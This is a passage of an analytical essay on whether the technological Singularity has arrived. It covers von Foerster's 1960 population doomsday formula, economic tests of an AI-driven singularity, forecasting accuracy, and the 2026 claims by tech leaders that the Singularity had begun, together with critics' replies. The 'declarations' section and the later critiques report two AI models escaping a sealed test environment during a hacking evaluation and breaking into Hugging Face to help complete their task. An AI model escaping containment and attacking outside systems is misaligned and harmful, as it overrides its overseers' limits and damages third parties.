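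The $1,000 computer is far behind Kurzweil's forecast, yet his date for human-level machines looks much more plausible than it did ten years ago, because better software and huge data centres have made up for the shortfall. Even if machines reach human level by 2029, as he predicted, part of his reasoning will have been wrong, which should make people less willing to trust the same reasoning about 2045.

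Kurzweil's economic forecasts are vaguer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* quotes his claim that the debts Americans worry about will look like "a molehill by 2040", and asks whether this feels true now that more than half the time between 2005 and 2040 has passed. Since 2005, federal debt has roughly doubled relative to the size of the American economy. Kurzweil could answer that most of the increase in exponential growth comes at the end, but he could say the same in 2035, so it would help to know what level of debt or income he expects by then.

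### A singularity dated 13 November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, forecast a singularity in the literal sense in a *Science* article titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They wrote that the human population would approach infinity on that date, which passed three weeks ago, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

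Population models usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population is better at keeping its members alive. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population N, and obtained

N = K/(T − t)^k,

where t is the date and T the date at which N becomes infinite. They fitted this to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best values were T = 2026.87, K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and k = 0.99. Since k is almost 1, the curve is nearly the simple hyperbola that comes from growth in proportion to the square of the population.

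A point 0.87 of the way through a year falls in mid-November, but the exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that von Foerster's article gave the date a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

The formula gives about 26.6 billion people for the start of 2020, when the true number was about 7.8 billion. Subtracting 2020 from 2026.87 leaves 6.87, raising that to the power 0.99 gives 6.74, and dividing 179 billion by 6.74 gives the formula's figure. Repeating the comparison for other years shows when the formula failed.

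| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The stated error in the date is too small to explain the prediction's failure. Moving T to 2032, the latest year in the range, and keeping the other constants still gives nearly 15 billion for 2020.

For over thirty years, though, the forecast did very well. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the date. Shendruk (2026) finds in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the formula worked until the 1990s. An extrapolation can therefore match new data for decades and then fail badly.

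By 1987, the growth rate showed that the population would fall behind the formula, although the total was still ahead. The formula requires the population to grow by a fraction 0.99/(T − t) each year, which is 1.7% in 1970 and 2.5% in 1987. The real rate peaked at about 2% and had fallen to about 1.8% by 1987. The total was still ahead that year only because the population had grown faster in the 1960s than the formula required.

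Even in 1960, someone could have worked out a date by which the formula would fail, by comparing the growth it required with how fast people can reproduce. From 2007 onwards it requires the population to grow by more than 5% a year. The highest birth rates ever recorded for whole countries are only a little above 5% of the population a year, and deaths keep growth below the birth rate. However well the formula fitted the past, it had to fail by about 2007 unless people found a new way to reproduce.

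The article also included a calculation relevant to Kelly's suspicion of charts on which the Singularity is always now. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures he could have had, would have dated doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The date did not move with the observer as more evidence came in. This is good evidence that the acceleration was real, but not enough to show that it would continue.

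Economists explain the long acceleration in growth by a loop in which more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) attributes the end of the acceleration to the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates as countries grow richer. The loop broke once extra output no longer produced extra people, which helps explain why income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily for 150 years instead of ever faster. If machines can do the work of people, extra output can buy extra workers again. So the failure of the 2026 prediction does not rule out another period of accelerating growth, but anyone who predicts one has to argue that the loop has closed again rather than simply extend the old curve.

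The Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev draws a different conclusion from such dates. In 2018 he fitted hyperbolas to two lists of major turning points in the history of life and humanity, one of which underlies a chart by Kurzweil, and got singularity dates of 2027 and 2029. He takes them to mark an inflexion point, after which the growth of complexity will gradually slow, as population growth has. His prediction is more specific than that of Johansen and Sornette, who expected a new pattern but didn't say which.

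Population supports Korotayev's reading only loosely, because its growth rate began to fall more than fifty years before the singular date. If the turning points of history followed the same pattern, the gaps between them should have started to lengthen long ago. The dates alone cannot settle the matter, since they show only roughly when the old pattern must end. But Korotayev's prediction can be tested after 2029 by checking whether the gaps between major innovations get longer. The AI results of 2026 are not what one would expect just before a general slowdown, though they do not rule one out.

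### Five missing milestones

Modis had already looked for signs of such a slowdown. He defined a milestone as a break in history comparable in importance to the internet, the transistor, nuclear energy or the discovery of the structure of DNA. In 2021 he reported that there had been no new milestones in the previous twenty years, although the exponential trend favoured by believers in the Singularity implied there should have been five.

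This is a good test because the trend implied how many milestones to expect and over what period. If milestones came at random with an average of five in twenty years, the chance of seeing none would be e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, so their absence is, at face value, a severe failure of the trend.

But someone has to decide what counts as a milestone, and here a critic of the theory decided. People also tend to recognise milestones late. When Bell Laboratories announced the transistor in 1948, *The New York Times* reported it in a column about radio. Modis's twenty years include the advance in neural networks around 2012 and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. In 2021 one could reasonably leave both off a list that started with nuclear energy, but omitting both is hard to defend after a year in which systems built on them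 solved famous open problems in mathematics.

With one milestone added, the exponential trend through past milestones still looks too steep, but the evidence against it is much weaker than it seemed. With an average of five, the chance of seeing no more than one milestone is about 4%, and the chance of seeing no more than two is about 12%. AI is also a problem for Modis's own S-curve, on which the gaps between milestones had already begun to lengthen. The test bears only on the trend, which Good's argument does not depend on.

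### Tests on the economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus avoided the problem of choosing milestones by using national statistics. He asked what those statistics should look like if computers were about to take over production. He set the threshold for an economic singularity at growth above 20% a year, several times the rate in the fastest booms of large rich countries.

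His main point is that a fast-improving product speeds up the whole economy only in proportion to its share of spending. If computing improves by 50% a year and makes up 2% of the economy, it adds about one percentage point to growth. To add twenty points, it would have to make up about 40%. Rapid progress in chips is therefore weak evidence of faster growth overall unless businesses spend a larger share of their money on machines as machines get cheaper. If they do, and machines can replace workers well enough, that share climbs towards 100% and the number of people no longer limits growth.

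He derived six tests from this. Three were negative, one was ambiguous and two were positive. The positive trends were so slow that simple extrapolation put the singularity about a century away or more, and he concluded that it was not near.

In 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updated the tests, keeping three of his indicators, dropping the others and adding several new ones. It grades each indicator as contradictory, neutral, mild or strong evidence of an economic transformation.

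| Expected sign | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines readily replace labour | Ambiguous | Left out: hard to measure |
| Productivity grows faster | Negative | Neutral |
| Owners of capital receive a rising share of income | Positive, but about 100 years away | Strong |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | Left out: direction unclear |
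| Computers and software form a rising share of capital | Positive, but over 100 years away | Mild or strong, on three measures |
| Gains in productivity escape the official statistics | Negative | Left out: hard to measure |

In the July update to its tracker, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated two of the twelve indicators strong, four mild and six neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence" of a transformation. The lab now counts real interest rates, which were neutral in the previous version, as mild evidence, on the theory that people who expect to be much richer soon will save only for a high return.

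Six of the twelve indicators count as evidence, which is mild if an indicator exceeds 80% of simulated histories and strong if it exceeds 95%. Chance alone would put two or three of the twelve in these two classes. But the simulations hold each trend flat after 2010, so an indicator that had been climbing since the 1990s can count as strong evidence just by continuing to climb, as both of the strong ones did. They are consistent with a transformation, but they would look much the same if computers had gone on spreading through offices as before. Growth in output and productivity, which would have to change in any economic singularity, shows no break.

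The update also casts doubt on one of Nordhaus's negative results. He expected an approaching singularity to make capital grow ever faster relative to output. The Stanford researchers think each machine would eventually produce more and more, so the ratio of capital to output would fall. If they are right, the absence of a rise was never evidence against the singularity. Whether an observation counts for or against a prediction depends on how the predicted event is supposed to work, and economists disagree about how a singularity would.

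Researchers also disagree about whether AI has already raised productivity growth. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view of Stanford's Erik Brynjolfsson that American productivity growth doubled in 2025 as firms began to profit from earlier investments in AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the recent figures resemble those from 2009, when output per hour rose because employers cut hours, rather than those from the late 1990s, when output grew by about 5% a year. Even if Brynjolfsson is right, economic growth is still far below 20%.

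A more basic weakness of Nordhaus's approach is that statistics describe the past. If machines began to improve themselves quickly only after crossing some threshold, the figures might look normal until shortly before growth took off. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, asks whether his tests are useful for forecasting AI at all. They have some use because a change large enough to remake the economy would probably begin in some industries before others and leave traces in the data. But they are much better at detecting a gradual approach than a sudden one.

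Investment is a more forward-looking measure, because companies spend money now on profits they expect later. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, by Wachter and Wachter, starts from the $380 billion that the five largest American technology firms spent on buildings and equipment in 2025, which forecasters expected to roughly double in 2026. Wachter and Wachter calculate that spending on this scale makes sense if a boom would multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. The spending is a large bet, but it is evidence only of what the firms believe will happen. Railway companies in the 1840s also invested as if enormous profits were coming, and many of their shareholders lost their money.

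The AI results of 2026 have changed Nordhaus's conclusion less than Modis's. A machine can prove in days a theorem that people failed to prove in a century, with almost no effect on national output that year. The small effect is a serious objection to the claim that the economic singularity is here, but it is hardly evidence against superhuman minds, which might take years to change what factories, hospitals and governments do.

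### Forecasts that came true too early

Over the past two years, AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected, so the missed dates of Good, Moravec and von Foerster do not establish a general rule that predictions about technology come true late or never. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts of AI, including his own, with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, greatly underestimated progress, and so did the public. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. What they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

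Some forecasts missed by a wide margin. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematical problems with answers that a computer can check. That was higher than most forecasters expected, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. Forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026 AI systems would succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take a skilled person three hours, and the systems reached that level in April.

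Nearly everyone failed to predict the progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens. Lower scores are better. Todd's score is (1 − 0.07)², or about 0.86, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. A single bad score proves little, since events with a 7% chance do happen, but the researchers' error is harder to excuse because it was the median of more than a thousand experts and was off by decades.

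Todd attributes part of his error to not fully appreciating that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. This mistake makes people miss the early part of any exponential. Modis warns against the opposite mistake of overlooking the limit at which growth levels off.

The forecasters underestimated some things, but they correctly expected no large effects on employment or national output by now. Events overall have moved at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of a very rapid takeoff, but revenue has grown faster than in the scenario. In it, the largest AI company has revenue of $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

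Other scorers have found better forecasts than Todd did. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were twenty points too low on a computer security test. The yearly State of AI Report publicly grades its own predictions, and of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. Todd also covers a short period in which AI progress sped up. That caused most of the misses he found, so they are not dozens of independent failures. Forecasters who learn from them could easily expect too much progress in the next two years.

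These people were forecasting test scores, revenue and solved problems, not the Singularity itself. Their forecasts had dates and agreed signs of success, and some covered parts of what Good, Vinge and Kurzweil predicted, which can succeed or fail separately. By the end of 2026 machines had solved famous problems that defeated the best mathematicians, as Good's argument would require of an ultraintelligent machine, but economic growth had not changed. A doubter who responded to Good's missed date by adding fifty years to any forecast about AI would have agreed with the survey's 2054, and would have been as wrong as Good was, but too late instead of too early.

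## Whether anyone could tell that it had begun

In 2026 several well-known people who had been forecasting the Singularity announced that it had begun, while others looked at the same events and denied it. They disagree partly because they define the Singularity differently. But even people who share a definition may be unable to tell that it has started, either because it has no sharp beginning or because they are badly placed to see it.

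### A moment, a period or a judgement in hindsight

How easy the Singularity would be to recognise depends largely on its speed. In his 2005 talk, Vinge said that a hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. A soft takeoff would last years, and people might argue about exactly when it began and ended. In a 2008 article quoted by Gizmodo, he imagined an experiment that transforms the world within hours. He based this partly on the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm, which in 2003 infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet in about ten minutes. Damien Broderick recalls in *Excerpts from The Spike* that Vinge once told an audience that shortly after the event they might see a mountain range to the west that they didn't remember.

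The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected the Singularity to be a period rather than a single event, with machines becoming more intelligent generation by generation. On this view, it may have no definite first day.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, thinks people will be able to identify the Singularity only in hindsight. He explains in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that an exponential curve always looks steep ahead and flat behind, so feeling that we have reached a critical point is no evidence that we have. He is right about the feeling, but hindsight doesn't help on a pure exponential either, because, as Modis pointed out, it has no "knee" to find. Looking back helps only if the growth rate changed or the curve passed a level that matters for another reason, such as the level at which machines become better than people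 at designing machines.

### What insiders and outsiders would see

Another difficulty, besides speed, is that what observers notice may depend on whether they take part. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) imagines a society of minds that run as software, whom he calls insiders, and ordinary humans who watch from outside.

Suppose faster computers speed up the insiders and their virtual surroundings equally, by a factor of 1,000. Life feels the same to the insiders, and they can detect the change only by looking at the outside world, where one second now seems to last nearly 17 minutes. They would find the humans there slower but no less intelligent. If the extra computing power goes into creating more minds instead, each mind stays as it was. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant,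 but Hutter doubts that its intelligence would keep growing without limit.

At first the outsiders can record the insiders and replay the recording in slow motion, although an hour of footage of life at 1,000 times human speed takes nearly six weeks to watch. They fall further behind until their equipment can no longer record everything. What they can still measure may look like noise, because insiders have reasons to compress their information, and perfectly compressed data contains no visible pattern. Hutter doubts that the outsiders would still connect what they see with intelligence. He asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group experiences one.

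The singularity could have happened even if nobody who witnessed it understood it. Hutter's examples also make the explosion unusually hard to see, because they change only the speed or number of minds. If a mind inside the software society had become better at thinking, it could return to problems it had once failed to solve and find them easy. And if the society kept turning more of the Earth into computers, which Hutter calls an outward explosion, humans would soon be competing with it for land and energy and could hardly overlook it.

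He also expects outsiders to lose track only late in the process, after they have seen thinking speed up and perhaps intelligence rise. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt that people could witness the height of an intelligence explosion, but not that they would notice its beginning.

### Vinge's signs

In *Signs of the Singularity*, Vinge (2008) discussed how the Singularity might show itself. He added Digital Gaia, a network of tiny processors embedded in everyday objects, to the four routes to the Singularity in his 1993 paper. He thought the route through the internet and its users would leave the most room to argue about whether the Singularity had happened, because there might be no explicit evidence of a superhuman being. He expected Digital Gaia to be harder to deny, since the everyday world would become noticeably strange.

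To track the approach of the Singularity, Vinge borrowed a picture from Hanson in which the tasks only humans can do are a continent, and automation is a sea rising around it. By the end of the twentieth century, the continent had become a group of islands. In 2026 the water reached research mathematics, which many people had taken for one of the highest islands. But no water level in the picture counts as the Singularity, except perhaps the one that covers the last island.

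Vinge was more specific about the signs of failure. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody learns to write software good enough for the hardware. Large projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Demand for better chips then falls, and manufacturers stop improving them even though physics would allow it. By 2040, elderly enthusiasts in retirement homes are asking where the Singularity is. So far the opposite has happened. Companies are spending record sums on chips, and AI systems write much of the software at the leading AI firms. This counts in Vinge's favour, but a technology can avoid this kind of failure and still not produce superhuman minds.

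People can also misread the signs. A writer for Edge (2013) declared that "all the symptoms are absent", because hardware was not running out of control and machines were no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s. The writer was looking for the symptoms that Vinge's essay had made famous. A year earlier, a neural network had won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which started the research that led to the systems of 2026, but it looked like a technical result about labelling photographs.

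### The declarations

The boldest announcements came within a few days of each other in July 2026. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models, during a test of their hacking skills, had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), the models were looking for material that would help them complete the test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said on a podcast that the Singularity had come. Elon Musk had written much the same a few days earlier, in reply to a post listing recent AI feats. 新智元's *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至* (2026) reproduces the list, which includes the Hugging Face attack, several mathematical results and many previously unknown security flaws that AI had found.

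In August the payments company Stripe gave a date for the singularity in a letter to its investors. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok that the singularity had begun, and he published the speech in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had made a more cautious remark in May, which appears in IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (2026). Altman had used the language of black holes a year before any of these statements, in a blog post called "The Gentle Singularity".

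| Speaker | Claim | Sign relied on | What would have counted against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | We are past the "event horizon" and the takeoff has started | AI abilities that keep improving and become routine | A lasting halt to AI progress |
| Hassabis, May 2026 | We are in the "foothills" of the Singularity | General progress in AI | AI progress levelling off well below human ability |
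| Musk, July 2026 | "We are in the Singularity" | A list of feats in mathematics and hacking | Errors in the results, or proof that people did the work |
| Altman, July 2026 | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | The contrast with ten years ago, when the idea was lunch-table talk | Hard to say, as the sign is so general |
| Stripe, August 2026 | It began on 1 January 2026 | A "huge increase" in the creation of new firms | Figures that show no such increase |
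| Clark, October 2026 | It has begun, on "convincing evidence" from this year | AI working at the frontier of science | No rise in the pace of science over the next few years |

Altman's 2025 remark is the hardest to check. Since nothing returns from beyond an event horizon, the remark most naturally means that nobody can now stop what is coming. The image suits a gentle transition, because an astronaut falling into a very large black hole would feel nothing special at the horizon. But physicists define the horizon by whether light will ever escape, so nobody can locate it exactly without knowing the whole future. In 2012, Hutter considered whether the Singularity was already unavoidable. He compared society to a spaceship that could in principle escape a nearby black hole but lacks the engines, and concluded that the answer depends on how much freedom to choose one thinks people and societies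 have.

A year later Altman said "This is the moment", but according to 新智元 he also said in the same interview that everything was growing exponentially and no single moment felt like the tipping point. The two statements are consistent if "moment" means something like an era, though that reading makes it hard to name an observation that would show him to be wrong.

Musk relied on more definite evidence, such as a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture, which anyone with the training can check. But no rule connects the feats to the conclusion, so we can't tell whether three of the five would have been enough, or whether the feats would have been enough without the hacking. According to Gizmodo's *What If This Was How You Found Out The Singularity Has Begun?* (2026), Musk has made the claim several times this year, so the July feats can't have been essential to it.

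Stripe's sign, a jump in the number of new firms, is the easiest to measure and probably the least relevant. Such a jump can have many causes. Applications to start businesses in the United States rose from about 3.5 million in 2019 to about 5.4 million in 2021, mainly because of the pandemic. To support Stripe's claim, someone would have to show that AI caused the increase of 2026, and that the increase is a sign of the Singularity and not just of cheaper software. Stripe admitted that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked". Its chief executive, Patrick Collison, had put the idea more carefully in February, when he said that people would look back on the first quarter of 2026 as the first quarter of the Singularity. He was predicting how people will later judge the period, and historians could one day prove him wrong.

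Clark gave the fullest argument. He defined the Singularity as a time when AI drastically speeds up scientific and technical progress, so that people struggle to keep up. He cited as evidence solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses designed from scratch, drugs that AI had largely designed, and systems that operate laboratory equipment. He added that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

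These examples show that AI can do valuable scientific work, but Clark's definition is about the pace of science as a whole. He expected the faster pace "in the coming years", and observed that research productivity has been falling for half a century. He had evidence that a cause of faster science had started to operate, but the faster pace itself was still a forecast, so "The singularity is here" is a little too strong. In his introduction to the published speech he wrote instead of its "early stages", which is closer to what Hassabis meant by foothills.

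### Forecasts from the far side

All of these speakers also described what comes next. Altman expects it to be "hugely positive". Clark predicted great wealth and potentially great peril. Hassabis expects a change 100 times as great as the Industrial Revolution, according to IT之家. Stripe envisions a "quadrillion-dollar world", according to TechSpot (2026).

If the Singularity is by definition the point after which nobody can foresee anything, these people contradict themselves. The obvious solution is to drop that part of the definition, as Bostrom recommended, and most of them seem to have done so without comment. Clark has slightly more to explain, because he quoted Vinge's description of a point where "our models must be discarded" and then told economists what to expect. He could reply that only some models will fail, but he would then have to say which, since his audience works with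 such models every day.

People who make forecasts can't then claim that the future is unknowable, but they do give others something to check. Clark's prediction about the pace of science is useful for this reason. Other forecasts are too loose to help much. Stripe's vision of a quadrillion-dollar world economy has little bearing on the Singularity without a date. The world economy produces about $120 trillion a year, so it would have to grow to a little more than eight times its current size. At an ordinary growth rate of 3% a year, that would take about 72 years without any Singularity. At 20% a year, the threshold Nordhaus chose for an economic singularity, it would take about 12. Hassabis's factor of 100 needs a measure, such as income per person, before anyone could find out whether he was right.

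The forecast that the outcome will be "hugely positive" is the boldest of these, because it concerns the outcome's value as well as its size. A list of solved mathematical problems doesn't support it, and the Hugging Face attack is, if anything, evidence against it.

### What Good, Vinge and Kurzweil would accept

Good would probably have rejected every claim that the event has arrived, though he could have accepted the word "foothills". His explosion starts with an ultraintelligent machine, and nobody has shown one to the public. According to IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, his idea had more to do with how the explosion begins than with how far or how fast it later goes. His test is therefore easier to pass in one respect, because it doesn't require a long runaway, but the machine still has to exist.

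Altman himself seems to agree that AI that surpasses human intelligence in every field does not exist yet, since in 2025 he predicted that it would arrive by 2030. Unless he has changed his mind, he thinks that we are in the Singularity and that the machines that were supposed to cause it have not been built yet.

It is less clear whether Vinge would have agreed that the Singularity had begun. In 2010 he still expected "creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension", and by that standard the declarations are premature. The sentence Clark quoted from him begins with the condition that "greater-than-human intelligence drives progress", and in October 2026 people still drove most progress. But Vinge also allowed for a soft takeoff with a disputed beginning, and for a superhuman mind made up of people and their networks. A team of mathematicians with the best AI systems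 can now do things that no human team could do before. Vinge might have counted that as the start of his internet route, and he expected people to disagree about when that route began.

Whether the Singularity has begun under Kurzweil's definition depends on the field. He meant progress too fast for unenhanced people to follow. Mathematicians who received 372 new results on one day in October were already in roughly that position, but nurses and builders were not. Kurzweil still expects human-level machines in 2029 and the Singularity around 2045, so he would presumably regard 2026 as a point on the way. He also expects people who merge with machines to keep up, so those best able to report on the Singularity might not experience it as a break.

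### The dissent

Some critics rejected the declarations because they were looking for a different sign that the Singularity had begun. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, that an AI would have to not only escape human control but also set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still working on a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

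Jackson is right about the incident, but Good's machine could fail his test. Good hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile, and a docile machine that invented everything for us would change history without choosing any goals of its own. Jackson's signs are better suited to detecting a loss of control, which could happen with machines less capable than Good's.

In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter write that "singularity" "has a precise meaning" with two parts: a machine that repeatedly improves itself, and machine intelligence that exceeds ours. They find neither. A language model's internal settings are fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. AI helps build its successors, but people start and direct the process.

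The fact that the machine's settings are fixed is not a strong objection. Good's argument requires a machine that can design a better machine, and it could do so without changing itself, just as human engineers build faster computers without rewriting their own brains. The objection that humans direct the work is stronger, though this is a matter of degree and the human share is shrinking.

Their other argument is that asking whether people or machines are more intelligent "does not compute", because there is no single scale on which to rank both. If so, the Singularity as they define it could never happen, and it would be odd to write in their headline that we are not in it *yet*. Good's definition avoids this problem, because a machine that surpassed everyone at every intellectual activity would be more intelligent however those activities were weighted. Similarly, a decathlete who beats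 you in all ten events is the better athlete, even if nobody can agree on how to weigh running against throwing. But without a single scale, we can't say whether the systems of 2026 are more intelligent than we are, since they are far ahead of us at some things and behind at others.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the AI industry, used Good's standard and called the claim that AI had passed it "laughable". He pointed to ten tasks that he and the researcher Miles Brundage had chosen as a test of human-level AI, including writing Oscar-worthy screenplays, drafting legal briefs without inventing cases, and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. People ought to agree on this sort of list beforehand. In November, as Aaronson reported, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which surely meets the standard for discoveries, but that is only one of the ten tasks. Seth set an even higher standard,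 saying the Singularity has to be "good at everything and change everything".

Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that the escape was a case of incompetent security and had nothing to do with superintelligence. He added that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint. His first point is persuasive, since a system that gets past weak security has shown little about how capable it is. But the comparison with flint leaves out how much of the work the tool does. People had to work out for themselves how to make a better flint axe, whereas AI can suggest improvements to AI. Crowcroft himself accepts that the point at which AI is mainly responsible for improving AI is "slowly arriving".

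Not every outside expert disagreed with Altman. The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible* describes the Singularity as the moment when AI becomes better than humans at generating results, which is a much easier test than Good's. In *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026), two South African experts agreed on the test but reached opposite verdicts. Their disagreement is more useful than most in this debate because better evidence could settle it. Similarly, better figures will settle an argument between two economists about whether a recession has begun if both define it as falling output, but not if one of them defines it as rising unemployment.

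### The claimants' interests

Critics of Stripe's letter focused on the company's motives. A Gizmodo writer noted that the people who announce the Singularity either have a financial stake in it or handle the money involved. The letter was about Stripe's purchase of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, reportedly for $7.5 billion or more. Stripe also sells billing services to AI companies, and it cited the supposed turning point as a reason to stay private. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when Altman spoke, and Clark's company sells the systems he was describing.

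This affects how much we learn from hearing the claims, but it doesn't make them false. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that the Singularity has begun. If an executive would be 90% likely to announce it if it had begun and 60% likely if it had not, the announcement should raise your estimate only to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.48), or about 27%. The same announcement from someone who would be just as likely to make it if it were true, but only 10% likely if it were false, should raise your estimate to about 69%.

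The executives, unlike most of their critics, can also see models that their companies have not released. Clark openly called himself both a narrator of events in AI and one of the people behind them. People who profit from AI also do not all make the same claims. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, profits from the AI boom as much as anyone, but he dismissed talk of the Singularity as speculation about a man-made concept. The best response to a possible bias is to look at the speaker's evidence, and Clark offered a good deal of it while Stripe offered very little.

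### The Industrial Revolution had no first day either

A defender can reply that critics are asking for a precision that no great change in history has had. Nobody denies that the Industrial Revolution happened, but historians disagree about when it started. Some date it to the 1760s, others to the 1780s, and some trace it back much further. Adam Smith hardly mentions steam power in *The Wealth of Nations*, which was published in 1776, the year James Watt's improved steam engines first came into use.

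People at the time could miss the start of faster growth because harvests also changed output from year to year. Suppose that growth in output rises from 0.1% to 1% a year, while good and bad harvests move each year's output up or down by about 5%. After five years, the faster growth has added less than 5%, no more than one good harvest could add. It begins to stand out only after about 11 years, when it has added about 10%. After 20 years it has added nearly 20%, and anyone with good records can see it.

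This reply answers the objection that an event with no starting date cannot be real. Vinge (2010) would have accepted only part of the comparison. He thought that the run-up to the Singularity might be understandable, but that its aftermath would differ in kind from that of the Industrial Revolution because the most intelligent players would no longer be human. By then he preferred to compare the Singularity to the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago. That explosion lasted for millions of years, though it looks sudden in the fossil record.

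A vague boundary is harmless only when there are clear cases on both sides of it. Britain was plainly not industrial in 1700 and plainly was by 1900, so it hardly matters where between those dates we draw the line. For the Singularity, we have only cases from before the boundary. Rapid growth can also fade. Iron production in China rose enormously in the eleventh century, along with trade and the size of cities, but this growth ended without leading to an industrial economy. Observers in China in 1078 and Britain in 1785 could both have pointed to furnaces, markets and clever machines as evidence of a new age, but only the observer in Britain would have been right.

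## Whether the concept should be dropped

Altman and Marcus could both be right about 2026 because they use "Singularity" in different senses, so the word may be more confusing than useful. Some critics would drop the concept, arguing that it makes no sense or that people believe in the Singularity only on faith.

### From nonsense to pseudoscience

The trilemma's author reaches the charge of nonsense by elimination. If "singularity" can't be meant literally, because nothing in nature becomes infinite, and can't be meant metaphorically, because the evidence fits an S-curve equally well, then no sense is left for it to have. The rest of the argument runs roughly as follows:

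1. The claims that a singularity will probably come soon, and that people should act to make it go well, both contain the term.
2. A claim that contains a nonsensical term is meaningless.
3. A meaningless claim is unfalsifiable.
4. By Popper's standard, an unfalsifiable claim is not scientific.
5. So AI researchers should give up the concept, stop looking for the right definition of it, and work on real problems.

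The trilemma's author adds that superhuman machines may still come, and that people can plan for the effects of AI without the concept.

None of these steps shows that the term is nonsensical. The case for that rests on the two earlier objections, which treat the prediction as improbable. But nobody can judge a prediction improbable without understanding it. We know that nobody will build a perpetual-motion machine because we know what such a machine would have to do. Eighteenth-century chemists gave up the idea that burning things release a substance called phlogiston partly because metals get heavier when they burn. That would have been no objection if "phlogiston" had meant nothing. So a stronger case for the first two objections leaves less reason to accept the third.

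The trilemma's author also complains that the Singularity has no precise definition that everyone accepts. But biologists still count species, even though they have proposed more than twenty definitions of a species that give different results in real cases. They just have to say which definition they are using when the difference matters.

### Hanson's earlier singularities

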